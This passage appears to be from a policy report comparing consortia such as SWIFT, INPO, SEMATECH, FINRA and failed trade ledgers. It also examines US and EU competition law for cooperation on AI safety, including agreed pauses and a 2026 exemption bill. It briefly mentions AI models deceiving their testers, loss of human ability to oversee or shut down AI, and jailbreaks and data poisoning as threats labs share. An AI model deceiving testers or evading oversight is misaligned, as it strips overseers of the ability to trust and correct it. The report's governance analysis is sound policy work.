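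ASX had none of the funding and voting problems of the trade platforms. It owned CHESS alone, and Australian brokers already depended on the system. When ASX stopped the project in November 2022, it wrote off A$245–255 million but kept its policy of paying 90% of underlying profit in dividends, according to ASX (2022). The news site Finextra reported that trading firms had spent an estimated A$100 million to prepare.

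Nine months before the cancellation, ASX told investors that the project was "progressing well". It later admitted that this was misleading, and a court ordered it to pay a penalty of A$20.5 million, according to *ASX ordered to pay $20.5 million penalty for misleading conduct* (2026), a statement by Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC.

Accenture's *ASX CHESS Replacement Application Delivery Review* (2022), which ASX commissioned, explains the technical problems. To change a record, the application sent a transaction to one computer, which passed it to the ledger. The ledger then sent the result back. If two transactions were sent to change the same shareholding during that round trip, the first succeeded and the second failed and had to start again. The developers grouped transactions into batches to reduce these conflicts, but the software limited the batch size. Settlement failed when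 testers loaded the system with more than 100,000 transactions.

Accenture also questioned why ASX needed a ledger, since ASX already had the final word on every record in CHESS.

Bad management contributed too. ASX and Digital Asset reported progress separately and argued about what the software had to do. Only 63% of the planned scope had reached ASX for testing, and repairs would affect about 45% of the functions already delivered. Legal academics Helen Bird and William Klein, whose evidence appears in the Parliament of Australia's *The ASX CHESS Replacement Project*, said ASX had never decided whether it wanted a like-for-like replacement or a system that could do much more. ASX replied that its users had rejected a like-for-like replacement and that it had settled the scope in 2018 after two years of consultation.

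Some of those users also suspected that ASX would use the new system to take over services that the users sold. Hapag-Lloyd feared something similar from Maersk, so a dominant owner can cause distrust even without a consortium.

ASX's second attempt helps show how much the ledger was to blame. ASX bought an existing product from Tata Consultancy Services. The first part, for clearing (working out what each broker owes), went live in April 2026, and ASX plans to switch on settlement in 2029, according to its *CHESS Public Roadmap Update* (2026). ASX expected the first part to cost close to A$125 million and the second A$270–320 million, according to FX News Group's *ASX announces implementation plan for Release 2 of CHESS system*. Together that is well above what it wrote off on the ledger, so replacing CHESS was always going to be hard. ASX gave up custom software along with the ledger, so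 it is impossible to tell which change helped more. The new system also has yet to take on settlement, where the ledger failed its load tests.

ASX's problems have continued since the ledger project ended. In September 2026, Australia's central bank said that ASX's clearing and settlement facilities still fell short in governance and risk management (The Business Times, *RBA says ASX clearing facilities still fall short in key areas*, 2026). After several outages and delays, the corporate regulator ordered ASX to hold an extra A$150 million in capital (The Straits Times, *Australia's ASX says 'turning point' reached after trading outages*, 2026).

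The CHESS ledger project failed even though it had one owner, captive users and plenty of money. But the fault that stopped it can't have closed Contour, which had so few transactions that even a very slow ledger could have kept up. TradeLens's ledger carried data on most of the world's container trade until its owners switched it off. Cost is a better technical explanation for Contour's closure, since komgo dropped its ledger-based letter of credit partly because of cost. A cheaper database would have let Contour's owners wait longer, but it would not have made their own staff use the system.

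### Ledgers that are still in use

Some ledger networks survived. The Global Shipping Business Network, which also built its platform on a ledger, outlived TradeLens. Euromoney's *What went wrong with the ASX blockchain landmark?* says the exchanges Deutsche Börse and Switzerland's SIX Digital Exchange were using the technology when ASX gave up on it.

SWIFT has now built a ledger as well. In July 2026, Swift (2026) announced that the ledger was ready for initial use and that 17 banks were preparing to pilot live payments. Each bank keeps its customers' deposits on its own ledger, and SWIFT's ledger coordinates payments between them. Swift (2026) had explained in March that SWIFT would run the shared ledger. Vendors once sold ledgers as a way to do without a central operator, yet the newest one belongs to the most established central operator in banking. SWIFT starts with thousands of connected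 banks, which Contour never had, but a pilot can't show whether banks will keep using the ledger.

### SWIFT and the bank that tried to go alone

In the early 1970s, banks sent each other payment instructions by telex, a network of teleprinters. An international payment often took more than ten messages. Each bank worded its messages differently, clerks calculated the security codes by hand, and the network was running out of capacity.

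Scott and Zachariadis report in *The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT)* that 68 banks from the United States and ten European countries paid for a study of a shared network. A group of 239 banks founded SWIFT as a cooperative on 3 May 1973 and put its headquarters in Brussels, partly to avoid choosing between New York and London.

First National City Bank of New York, now Citibank, had joined the study but also developed its own message format, MARTI. It told the banks it dealt with that after 31 March 1975 it would send back any instructions in another format. Many banks, especially in Europe, refused to depend on a competitor's standard. First National City closed MARTI in 1977, the year SWIFT carried its first message.

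Scott and Zachariadis credit the ultimatum with a "decisive landslide" towards SWIFT. Their own figures suggest a smaller effect, with membership rising from 239 before the ultimatum to 270 at the end of 1975. Most of the growth came later, and 518 institutions had connected by the launch, according to Swift's *Our story*. But the ultimatum may have kept existing members from drifting away, which a membership count would not show.

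SWIFT and MARTI make an unusually fair comparison because both began in 1973, served the same banks and tried to replace the same telex messages. But one bank controlled MARTI, while SWIFT's users owned it together. The comparison is better evidence for neutral control than anything in the history of TradeLens, whose weak revenue could also explain its failure.

SWIFT also had more time than Contour to become self-supporting. The founding banks supplied share capital, and SWIFT borrowed money and leased equipment until it could cover its costs, about five years after its founding. It had repaid the first loans by 1982. Contour had been open for only three years when its owners stopped funding it.

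SWIFT's rules also make it hard for a bank to own part of the network without using it. Members undertake to send a substantial part of their messages through it. Every three years SWIFT reallocates its shares according to how much each member uses the network, so a bank that stops using it loses influence. The 25 board seats are spread across countries, and even the largest countries get no more than two each. The strongest reason for a bank to stay is that leaving would cut it off from the others.

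Scott and Zachariadis thank a SWIFT executive for arranging some of their research funding. They kept editorial control, but they may be a little generous about the cooperative spirit of the early years. The ownership rules and the repayment of the loans don't depend on their view of that spirit.

### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a panel set up by President Carter recommended an industry body to promote safety, according to Claims Journal (2010). The electric utilities then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund. INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other plants, and rates how well the plant is run. According to the US audit office GAO, the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), still licenses plants, inspects them and fines their owners.

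No law requires a utility to join INPO, but Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, says a non-member plant would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He traces the industry's cooperation to the Price-Anderson Act, under which plant owners in effect insure each other against a large accident. The owner of a well-run plant may have to help pay for an accident at a badly run one, and so has a direct reason to want the other plant inspected.

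INPO's ratings also affect what each plant pays for insurance, according to a slide presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The reports are confidential. If a plant does not improve, INPO takes the matter to the company's board, and the pressure can lead to new executives or a shutdown. Northwood University says the lowest rating forces a plant to close, but that seems less likely because the NRC holds the power to license plants.

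Some members challenged INPO during its first five years. A group of senior executives reviewed it and gave it more authority. A trade finance platform might have lost those members, but a utility that left INPO would still have needed insurance and faced the NRC.

The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls the arrangement unique because the industry oversees INPO while giving it "ample authority" to press individual members for change. Other industries have found it attractive. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Bill Reilly, co-chair of the presidential commission on the spill, said the commission might recommend something similar for offshore drilling, but only in addition to strong federal regulation.

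INPO's long life doesn't prove that it made plants safer, because the NRC was regulating the same plants the whole time and INPO's effect is hard to separate from the NRC's.

### SEMATECH and the subsidy

Fourteen leading American chip makers founded SEMATECH in 1987 to improve manufacturing technology, because they were losing market share. The federal government contributed $100 million a year, about half the budget. The members kept SEMATECH going after the federal money ended in 1996.

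*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) tests two ideas about how SEMATECH affected its members' own research spending. It might have committed them to spend more on research that benefits the whole industry, which firms tend to neglect because competitors can copy the results. Or it might have let them share work that each would otherwise have done alone, and so spend less. Only the first effect would justify a subsidy, because firms already have a reason to share work when it saves them money.

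Irwin and Klenow compared members with other American semiconductor firms and found that members spent roughly $300 million a year less in total, about three times the subsidy. A later reassessment, *SEMATECH Revisited*, describes the effect as small and only marginally statistically significant, so the exact figure deserves little confidence.

The US audit office was more favourable in 1992, saying SEMATECH had shown that such a consortium could help improve an industry's technological position. Both studies could be right, though Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing* presents them as opposites. Members may have got better equipment while spending less to get it.

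In an AI evaluation pool, a similar drop in spending could be good or bad. Nobody loses if six labs share one biological safety test instead of each writing the same one. But if each lab cuts its safety team because it expects the pool to find the problems, the public faces more risk, as in the security model by Gordon and colleagues. A government that helps fund a pool could require each lab to maintain its own safety spending as a condition of the money.

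### FINRA and the power to expel

FINRA, which regulates brokers, took its present form in 2007, though its main predecessor dates from 1939. The Cato Institute explains that FINRA and its predecessors have relied on the industry to write rules, inspect firms, investigate violations and discipline or expel members. The Securities and Exchange Commission reviews those rules. Because brokers have to belong and pay, FINRA's income is secure and expulsion is a severe penalty.

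In April, Thomas (2026) proposed a federally supervised body for AI like FINRA, three months before Hassabis published his own version. Hassabis's plan won praise from Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who rarely agree, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

An article in Lawfare says the Frontier Model Forum would need legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight to become a body of this kind. The planned Standards Authority also lacks all three, so FINRA's long survival is evidence only for the earlier version with federal oversight. INPO is a closer precedent for a private authority, but insurers and a strong regulator backed it.

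FINRA also has critics. Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) cites an earlier Examiner article that called for abolishing such bodies, on the grounds that they are opaque and use powers that belong to government. Compulsory membership keeps a body running whether or not its members or the public think it does a good job.

### Survivors and failures side by side

The table compares these four bodies and the Digital Container Shipping Association (DCSA) with six failures. "Outside pressure" means something beyond the founders' control made it harmful to do nothing. "Secure funding" means the owners could not easily stop paying at the next budget round, or the body soon earned its own income. The ratings are judgements, and some could reasonably go the other way.

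| Body | Narrow purpose | Outside pressure | Compulsory membership | Secure funding | Neutral control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lasted** | | | | | |
| SWIFT | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| INPO | Yes | Yes | In effect | Yes | Yes |
| SEMATECH | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| FINRA | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| DCSA | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| **Failed** | | | | | |
| we.trade | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
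| B3i | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Marco Polo | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Contour | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| TradeLens | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Libra | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |

A narrow purpose does little to distinguish the bodies that lasted from those that failed, since four of the five survivors had one and so did four of the six failures. Neutral control distinguishes them no better. Both may still help a body get started, as SWIFT's victory over MARTI suggests, but Contour had both and still closed.

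Outside pressure distinguishes the survivors from the failures much better. Four of the survivors had it and none of the failures did. It probably helps by making it worse for a member to leave. A bank that gave up on Contour went back to the paperwork it already knew, whereas a bank that gave up on SWIFT in 1975 faced an overloaded telex network and a competitor's ultimatum.

DCSA is an exception to the pattern, because its founders had no accident or crisis to respond to. It only writes standards, so it needs less to keep its members together. SWIFT and SEMATECH also show that a body can last without compulsory membership.

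Secure funding also separates the bodies that lasted from those that failed, but hindsight makes it look more decisive than it was. In 1973 nobody could have known that SWIFT would repay its loans, and B3i's backers included some of the world's largest insurers. A founder can observe only the commitments that owners have signed, so these deserve more attention than the owners' wealth.

With only eleven bodies, a pattern is easy to find by accident. If someone picked a trait in advance and exactly five of the eleven had it, the chance that those five would happen to be the survivors is 1 in 462. But anyone who already knows which bodies survived can keep trying traits until one fits. Using a ledger, for example, separates the two groups perfectly, since all six failures used one and none of the five survivors started with one. Adding the Global Shipping Business Network to the table would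 break that pattern, so the result depends heavily on which bodies are included.

The failures are not independent of each other either. All six began within a few years, when interest in ledgers peaked, and some banks backed more than one, so a few large banks losing interest could account for several closures. The survivors are in the table because they became well known. A proper test of outside pressure would take every industry body founded after an accident or a threat of regulation, including those that closed quietly, and count how many lasted.

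The table can rule out some simple explanations, such as that rivals can't share infrastructure or that neutral ownership is enough, but we can't use it to estimate how much any trait raises the odds of survival. The comparisons between SWIFT and MARTI and between ASX's two attempts to replace CHESS are more informative because fewer things differ within each pair.

### Where AI differs from banking and trade

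There are only about half a dozen frontier developers, so their leaders could all meet in one room. But with so few members, each departure would matter more. A trade platform could lose one bank in twenty and carry on, but if one developer in six left an AI body, it might be the one with the most dangerous model.

AI also changes faster than these bodies could work. SWIFT sent its first message four years after its founding, and INPO needed five years to settle its authority. SWIFT's founders could plan around a payment message that would look much the same ten years later. An AI developer may release several generations of models in four or five years, and a safety test written for the first could be useless for the last.

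Secrets are worth more in AI. A bank reveals none by using the same message format as a competitor. Most American utilities had local monopolies in 1979, so one plant could tell another how it had fixed a faulty valve without losing customers. A lab that explains how a model learned to deceive its testers may reveal how it trains its models, and competitors would pay a great deal for that information. SEMATECH is the closest of the four comparisons on this point because its members had similar secrets, but they were sharing work on manufacturing and did not have to disclose their failures.

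The largest difference is that an AI disaster could harm millions of people who have no connection with any developer, whereas the trade platforms' owners, staff and customers bore most of the losses when the platforms closed. Nuclear power had the same problem, and the Price-Anderson Act made plant owners share part of the cost of an accident. AI developers have no comparable scheme, so they have less reason to inspect each other. A government could create one by making every frontier developer contribute to compensation after a major accident at any of them. Careful labs would then have a financial reason to demand inspections of careless ones, though they might also press for rules that kept new competitors out.

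Survival is also a weaker sign of success for an AI safety body, because the public bears the harm. A trade platform that nobody needs eventually runs out of money, but a safety body can collect its members' fees for decades without finding a dangerous flaw, and its members may be content with that. Anyone judging a safety body should ask which problems it has found and what developers changed as a result.

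## Cooperating within competition law

Every shared body depends on agreements between competitors, and competition law (called antitrust law in the United States) makes some of those agreements illegal. Most of the safety work AI developers want to do together is probably lawful in the United States, but an agreement to slow down development may not be. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for antitrust permission to make such an agreement.

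### How American courts sort agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover almost any contract, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They use two main tests to identify these, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies them to AI labs.

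Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se". If competitors agree to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, a plaintiff only has to prove the agreement to win, whatever the competitors' reasons. Felstead gives the example of two labs that agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that both can afford safety research. That could count as price-fixing even if they spent all the extra money on safety.

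Judges assess most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can answer by showing a benefit to competition, such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

Both tests require an agreement, so Section 1 does not apply to a lab that pauses on its own, even under public pressure.

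The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce competition law for the federal government, but state attorneys general and private companies can also sue, so informal reassurance from a federal official does not remove the risk of a lawsuit. A private plaintiff that wins collects three times its losses. Each defendant is liable for the whole sum, so the smallest member of a consortium could end up paying the other members' shares.

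### Five agreements, from safest to riskiest

The placements below are predictions from cases in other industries.

| What the developers agree to do | Likely treatment | What adds to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share a vulnerability | Rule of reason, low risk | Mentioning prices, customers or launch dates |
| Share test results | Rule of reason, low to moderate risk | Covering models that are not yet on sale |
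| Adopt a common safety standard | Rule of reason, moderate risk | Letting competitors control the vote, or capping safety |
| Refuse to deal with firms that fail the standard | Either test, high risk | Controlling something the excluded firm needs |
| Slow down releases | Possibly condemned outright | Making the commitment binding |

A warning that a jailbreak works on several models contains no pricing information and helps every recipient improve its product. Members should still keep commercial details out of these warnings. According to ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, the Justice Department believes that exchanging information can break the law even without explicit price-fixing.

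In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Felstead sees the restriction to public models as a possible shortcoming, since earlier tests would allow more proactive monitoring. But the restriction was cautious from a competition law standpoint, because a rival could learn from an unreleased model's results how good the next product is and roughly when to expect it.

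A common standard can break the law by limiting how safe products become. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology that cleans diesel exhaust. The companies could clean it better than the law required but had agreed not to compete on doing so. An AI safety standard should therefore set a minimum that any developer is free to exceed.

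Refusing to deal with firms that fail a standard is much riskier. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), the US Supreme Court let a maker of gas heaters sue a trade association that had denied its heater a seal of approval. Gas companies in the association would not supply gas to heaters without the seal, and the maker alleged that the tests were arbitrary and influenced by its competitors. Since a 1985 decision, courts have been more reluctant to condemn boycotts outright unless the firms behind them have market power or control something that competitors need.

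Some frontier developers do control such a thing, because they rent out the data centres that smaller labs use. If they agreed not to serve any lab that failed a test, they would be in much the same position as the gas companies. It would be safer for the shared body to publish the results and let each company decide separately whom to serve. Giving only some companies access to a model can also cause competition problems. ProMarket raises this concern about Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic let a group of large firms use its Mythos model early to secure their own systems.

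### Why an agreed pause is the hardest case

In a June 2026 Anthropic Institute essay on AI systems that might design their own successors, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that such a deal is legally difficult because it looks like a restriction of output. Written commitments, duties to notify each other, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause more effective, but they would also give a plaintiff clear evidence of an agreement.

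Felstead compares four versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

- Each lab decides for itself whether to pause. This carries little legal risk, but a lab has no assurance that the others will stop.
- The labs sign a contract to pause together. A court might condemn this outright.
- Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose findings trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work.
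- A law requires the pause. Labs that obey it are not conspiring, so there is no antitrust problem.

There is some chance that courts would judge the auditor version under the rule of reason. Courts let sports teams agree on rules because without shared rules there would be no matches to sell, and labs could argue that their products need joint safety checks in the same way. The argument is weak for a product already on sale, since the labs have shown they can sell it without the agreement.

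Even under the rule of reason, the labs would have to show that their agreement benefits competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", so defendants can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

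Labs can argue that an agreement helps competition. If hospitals buy more AI systems once they can compare safety results, a shared test has a benefit that a court can weigh. An agreement to sell nothing new for six months has no obvious benefit of that kind. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause, because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the labs. But a lab's lawyers would have to advise it before any court had ruled on the question.

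### When members capture a standards body

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. The society wrote a boiler code that most US states had adopted. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for the device, and one of its executives was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted that part of the code.

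When a small company, Hydrolevel, began winning customers with a different design, McDonnell & Miller asked the society about designs of that type. The subcommittee's chairman helped word the question and also wrote the reply, which suggested that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used the reply against Hydrolevel. The Supreme Court held the society liable for what its volunteers had done in its name, even though the society had gained nothing from the scheme.

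In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel tubing packed a vote of the National Fire Protection Association to keep plastic tubing for electrical wires in buildings out of its code. A panel of the association had approved the plastic tubing. The steel makers recruited 230 people to join the association, paid for them to attend its annual meeting, and had them vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. They broke none of the association's rules. They argued that they were really lobbying the governments that would adopt the code, but the Court did not accept this as a defence.

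A founder can guard against both kinds of capture. Nobody whose employer makes or competes with a product should help interpret a rule about it. The body should publish its reasons and let its decisions be appealed to people who took no part in them. It should also limit how many votes any company can bring to a meeting, directly or by paying for other people's membership. If the three founders of the planned Standards Authority control how it interprets its tests, the Authority could be liable for what they do in its name.

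### Which protections exist

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC jointly stated that antitrust should not be a "roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Companies had told the agencies that their lawyers advised against sharing such information. The statement described only how the two agencies would enforce the law, so it did not prevent lawsuits by private parties or states.

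Congress went further in December 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects private firms from antitrust liability when they share certain information, or help each other, for cybersecurity purposes. The protection could cover a report of attackers stealing a model's weights, but probably not a report that a model had deceived its testers. Congress let the law lapse in the autumn of 2025 and then revived it only for short periods, so members should check that it is in force before relying on it.

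The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 limits what members of a joint project can lose in an antitrust suit. It requires courts to use the rule of reason for joint research. If the partners notify the federal agencies within 90 days of signing, a plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, plus interest and costs, instead of the usual three times its losses.

A 2004 law extended this protection to standards organisations, but not to the companies that take part. The organisation must also be open, balance the interests involved, and provide due process and appeals. A body run by three developers would struggle to meet those conditions. The conditions for joint research are less demanding, so a testing pool with a signed charter could probably use the 1993 law. But engineers who phone each other about a new attack usually have no contract to notify.

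A consortium can also describe its plans to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Neither binds private plaintiffs. Because both often take months, they suit the design of an exchange better than a decision about an urgent warning.

Companies could also consult general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the two agencies issued in 2000 and withdrew in late 2024. By June 2026, the agencies had opened a public inquiry into a replacement, and RAND and several other organisations asked the agencies to cover AI safety in it. In mid-November, competition experts were still calling for such guidance.

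### European law

The European Union also bans agreements that restrict competition, but its treaty allows an exception under four conditions. The agreement must improve production or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary, and leave enough competition in the market. Labs can use this exception to argue that a restriction's benefits outweigh its harm to competition, but they have to prove that it meets all four conditions.

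Joint research has its own exemption, which the European Commission renewed in 2023. In a passage Felstead quotes, the Commission expects the most progress when partners bring complementary skills. But competitors qualify automatically only if their combined market share is 25% or less, and the leading AI developers together might well exceed that. An agreement to limit output or sales would generally lose the exemption whatever the partners' market share.

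The Commission's guidelines treat a standard as low-risk if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and access is on fair terms. A compulsory standard that only frontier developers can help write fails two of these conditions, so the Commission would have to examine it more closely. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, and an American exemption would not protect against them.

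### A shipping agreement and two climate alliances

The carriers that joined TradeLens knew they could share data because shipping has its own antitrust exemption. Under the Shipping Act of 1984, carriers file their agreements with the Federal Maritime Commission. An agreement normally takes effect after 45 days, and antitrust law then does not apply to what it covers. The Commission can ask for more information and can sue to stop an agreement that would unreasonably raise costs or reduce service.

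Maersk, MSC, CMA CGM and other carriers filed an agreement to cooperate on TradeLens, and it took effect in early 2020. They had a written agreement that outsiders could read, a regulator that knew their industry and a fixed date by which they could start. AI developers have no equivalent procedure. An exemption from competition law that copied it would probably meet less suspicion than one that let companies notify the government in secret.

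Insurers and banks had no such exemption when they made joint climate promises. Eight large insurers founded the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in 2021 to cut the emissions linked to the businesses they insured. Munich Re left in March 2023, citing antitrust risk, and others followed. In May, 23 Republican state attorneys general warned the remaining members that their joint targets might be illegal. More than half of the roughly thirty members left that spring, and the alliance closed in 2024.

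The Net-Zero Banking Alliance lost the six largest American banks between December 2024 and January 2025, just before President Trump returned to office, and closed in October 2025. No court had ruled that either alliance broke the law. The effect of the legal threat is hard to judge, because members also faced political attacks and may have been glad to drop expensive promises. Munich Re's early departure is the best evidence that lawyers' advice mattered, since it came before the attorneys general wrote their letter.

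AI developers face the same combination of legal and political pressure. When members of an alliance promise to restrict their own business, they give a hostile official something to investigate and give any member who wants to leave a respectable reason to do so. An exchange that only passes on warnings is much harder to challenge.

### The exemption bill of 2026

On 23 July 2026, Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to protect AI developers from antitrust liability, with Republican Jim Banks as cosponsor. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced the House version (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). That version has five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics (*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*,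 2026).

The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six risks:

- theft, copying or use of AI by a hostile state in a way that threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee AI or shut it down
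- AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to any of these
- unauthorised access that could lead to any of these or that benefits a hostile state.

Fraud, discrimination and harm to children are not on the list unless they arise through one of these risks.

Companies could share information and help each other counter the listed risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI if they first notified the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the scope of the restriction. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of their conduct had another purpose.

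The bill's safeguards are weaker for delays than for sharing. The clause that rules out price-fixing, market division and boycotts mentions only sharing. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists those acts as illegal without mentioning this limit. A delay would still have to serve only a security purpose, which should exclude most disguised boycotts. But the bill sets no waiting period after the notice and no date by which a delay must end. The notice would also stay secret, so a customer or smaller competitor might never learn why several companies had postponed their products at once.

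Latta's earlier version from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have given federal agencies more power. Companies would also have had to notify the FTC, and would have lost their protection if either agency determined that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. Under the July bill, the Justice Department would have to convince a court of this.

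Supporters also tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow version in it earlier in the year. The separate Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws to the sharing* (2026). If Congress does not pass that bill before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

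### Arguments for and against an exemption

Schnabel and Crane argue for the bill in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. They disclose that their organisation, the Law Reform Institute, gave input to the bill's sponsors. Their main example is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. Detecting a distillation campaign may require account records and network addresses from several companies, because each sees only part of the traffic.

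Schnabel and Crane also argue that distillation is a reason to coordinate delays. If three American labs have similar new models, a foreign lab needs access to only one of them to distill, so a lab that restricts its own release gains little unless the others do the same. Government testing creates a similar problem. An executive order asks developers to let the government examine new models for 30 days before release. A lab that allowed 90 days might lose two months of sales to a rival, and an agreement among labs to allow 90 days might be illegal.

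A simpler solution to the second problem is for the government to require 90 days from everyone, so that no lab has to make an agreement with a competitor. Congress may be slow to pass such a requirement, but the exemption would also need to go through Congress.

Opponents think developers want the exemption for commercial reasons. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said in September that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and antitrust exemptions (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The same day, Senator Ted Cruz accused AI executives of trying to lock in a monopoly, and Senator Josh Hawley said he would "absolutely not" consent (Politico report reposted by Mark, 2026, *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*). Both senators are Republicans on the committee that has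 the bill.

The administration described the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership.

It is reasonable to suspect commercial motives when leading developers agree to a delay. They would keep selling their existing models during the delay, while a newcomer that needed a better model to attract customers would have to wait. The leaders would also spend less on racing each other. They might sincerely want the delay for safety and still profit from it, and a court would struggle to separate the two motives.

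In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts whether safety cooperation needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies or quick business review letters, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One warned that industries had often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another feared that if agencies began weighing safety against competition, they would soon be asked to weigh every other social goal.

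Congress could pass the part of the bill on sharing without the part on delays. The sharing part resembles the 2015 cybersecurity law, and the Trump administration promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation. If Congress also wants to allow delays, it could require a public filing and a waiting period, as it does in shipping, and also set an end date for each delay. The agreement could be public while its security details stay confidential.

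### Whether the law stops sharing or excuses its absence

The best evidence that competition law stops AI labs from sharing comes from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. He testified that, because of antitrust concerns, its members had been cautious even about identifying distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Distillation is a good test because it costs every leading lab money, which gives them all a commercial reason to cooperate. If they still hold back, legal advice is a more likely explanation than rivalry. But Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from an exemption, and his testimony doesn't show what their lawyers told them.

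Schnabel and Crane also report that employees of leading developers often blame in-house lawyers in private discussions. This is plausible, because a lawyer gets little credit for approving a harmless exchange but may cost the company a fortune by approving an illegal one. Schnabel and Crane cite no case in which an agency or court punished competitors for exchanging security warnings.

Developers have also cooperated without an exemption. The Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and three companies are planning a common standards authority. The legal risk did not prevent these efforts. It may have narrowed them, for example by keeping unreleased models out of the tests, but secrecy about future products would have had the same effect.

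Cybersecurity provides partial evidence of what happens when Congress removes the legal risk. The government's Automated Indicator Sharing exchange lost most of its participants from 2020 to 2023, while the 2015 law was in force. Legal protection was not enough to keep them, though even more might have left without it.

Competition law could therefore plausibly prevent labs from agreeing to a pause or acting jointly against distillation, but it is a poor excuse for withholding an ordinary safety warning. A founder can find out whether a company's objections are legal by giving its lawyers a written plan limited to technical information and offering to request a business review letter. If the company still refuses after a favourable answer, its objections are probably commercial.

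## Setting up an incident and threat exchange

Besides voluntary sharing and mandatory reporting, the Frontier Model Forum's brief of May 2026 describes a third task, incident response, in which a developer contains the damage and recovers from it. One body can help with all three, but it needs different rules for each, because an engineer may tell a colleague at a rival lab things that the lab would never volunteer to a regulator.

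The Frontier Model Forum has taken on only information sharing. In slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, it described itself as "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

### What the Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum worked with its members' experts and lawyers for about a year to settle the scope and legal protections of its information-sharing agreement, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. During that time it also tried something simpler, alerting researchers at the other members when Anthropic published new jailbreaks or OpenAI published reports on misuse. All six members signed the agreement in March 2025.

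They may share information of three kinds:

- vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak or a way to poison training data
- threats, meaning people who try to break into or manipulate a model, and their methods
- "capabilities of concern", such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

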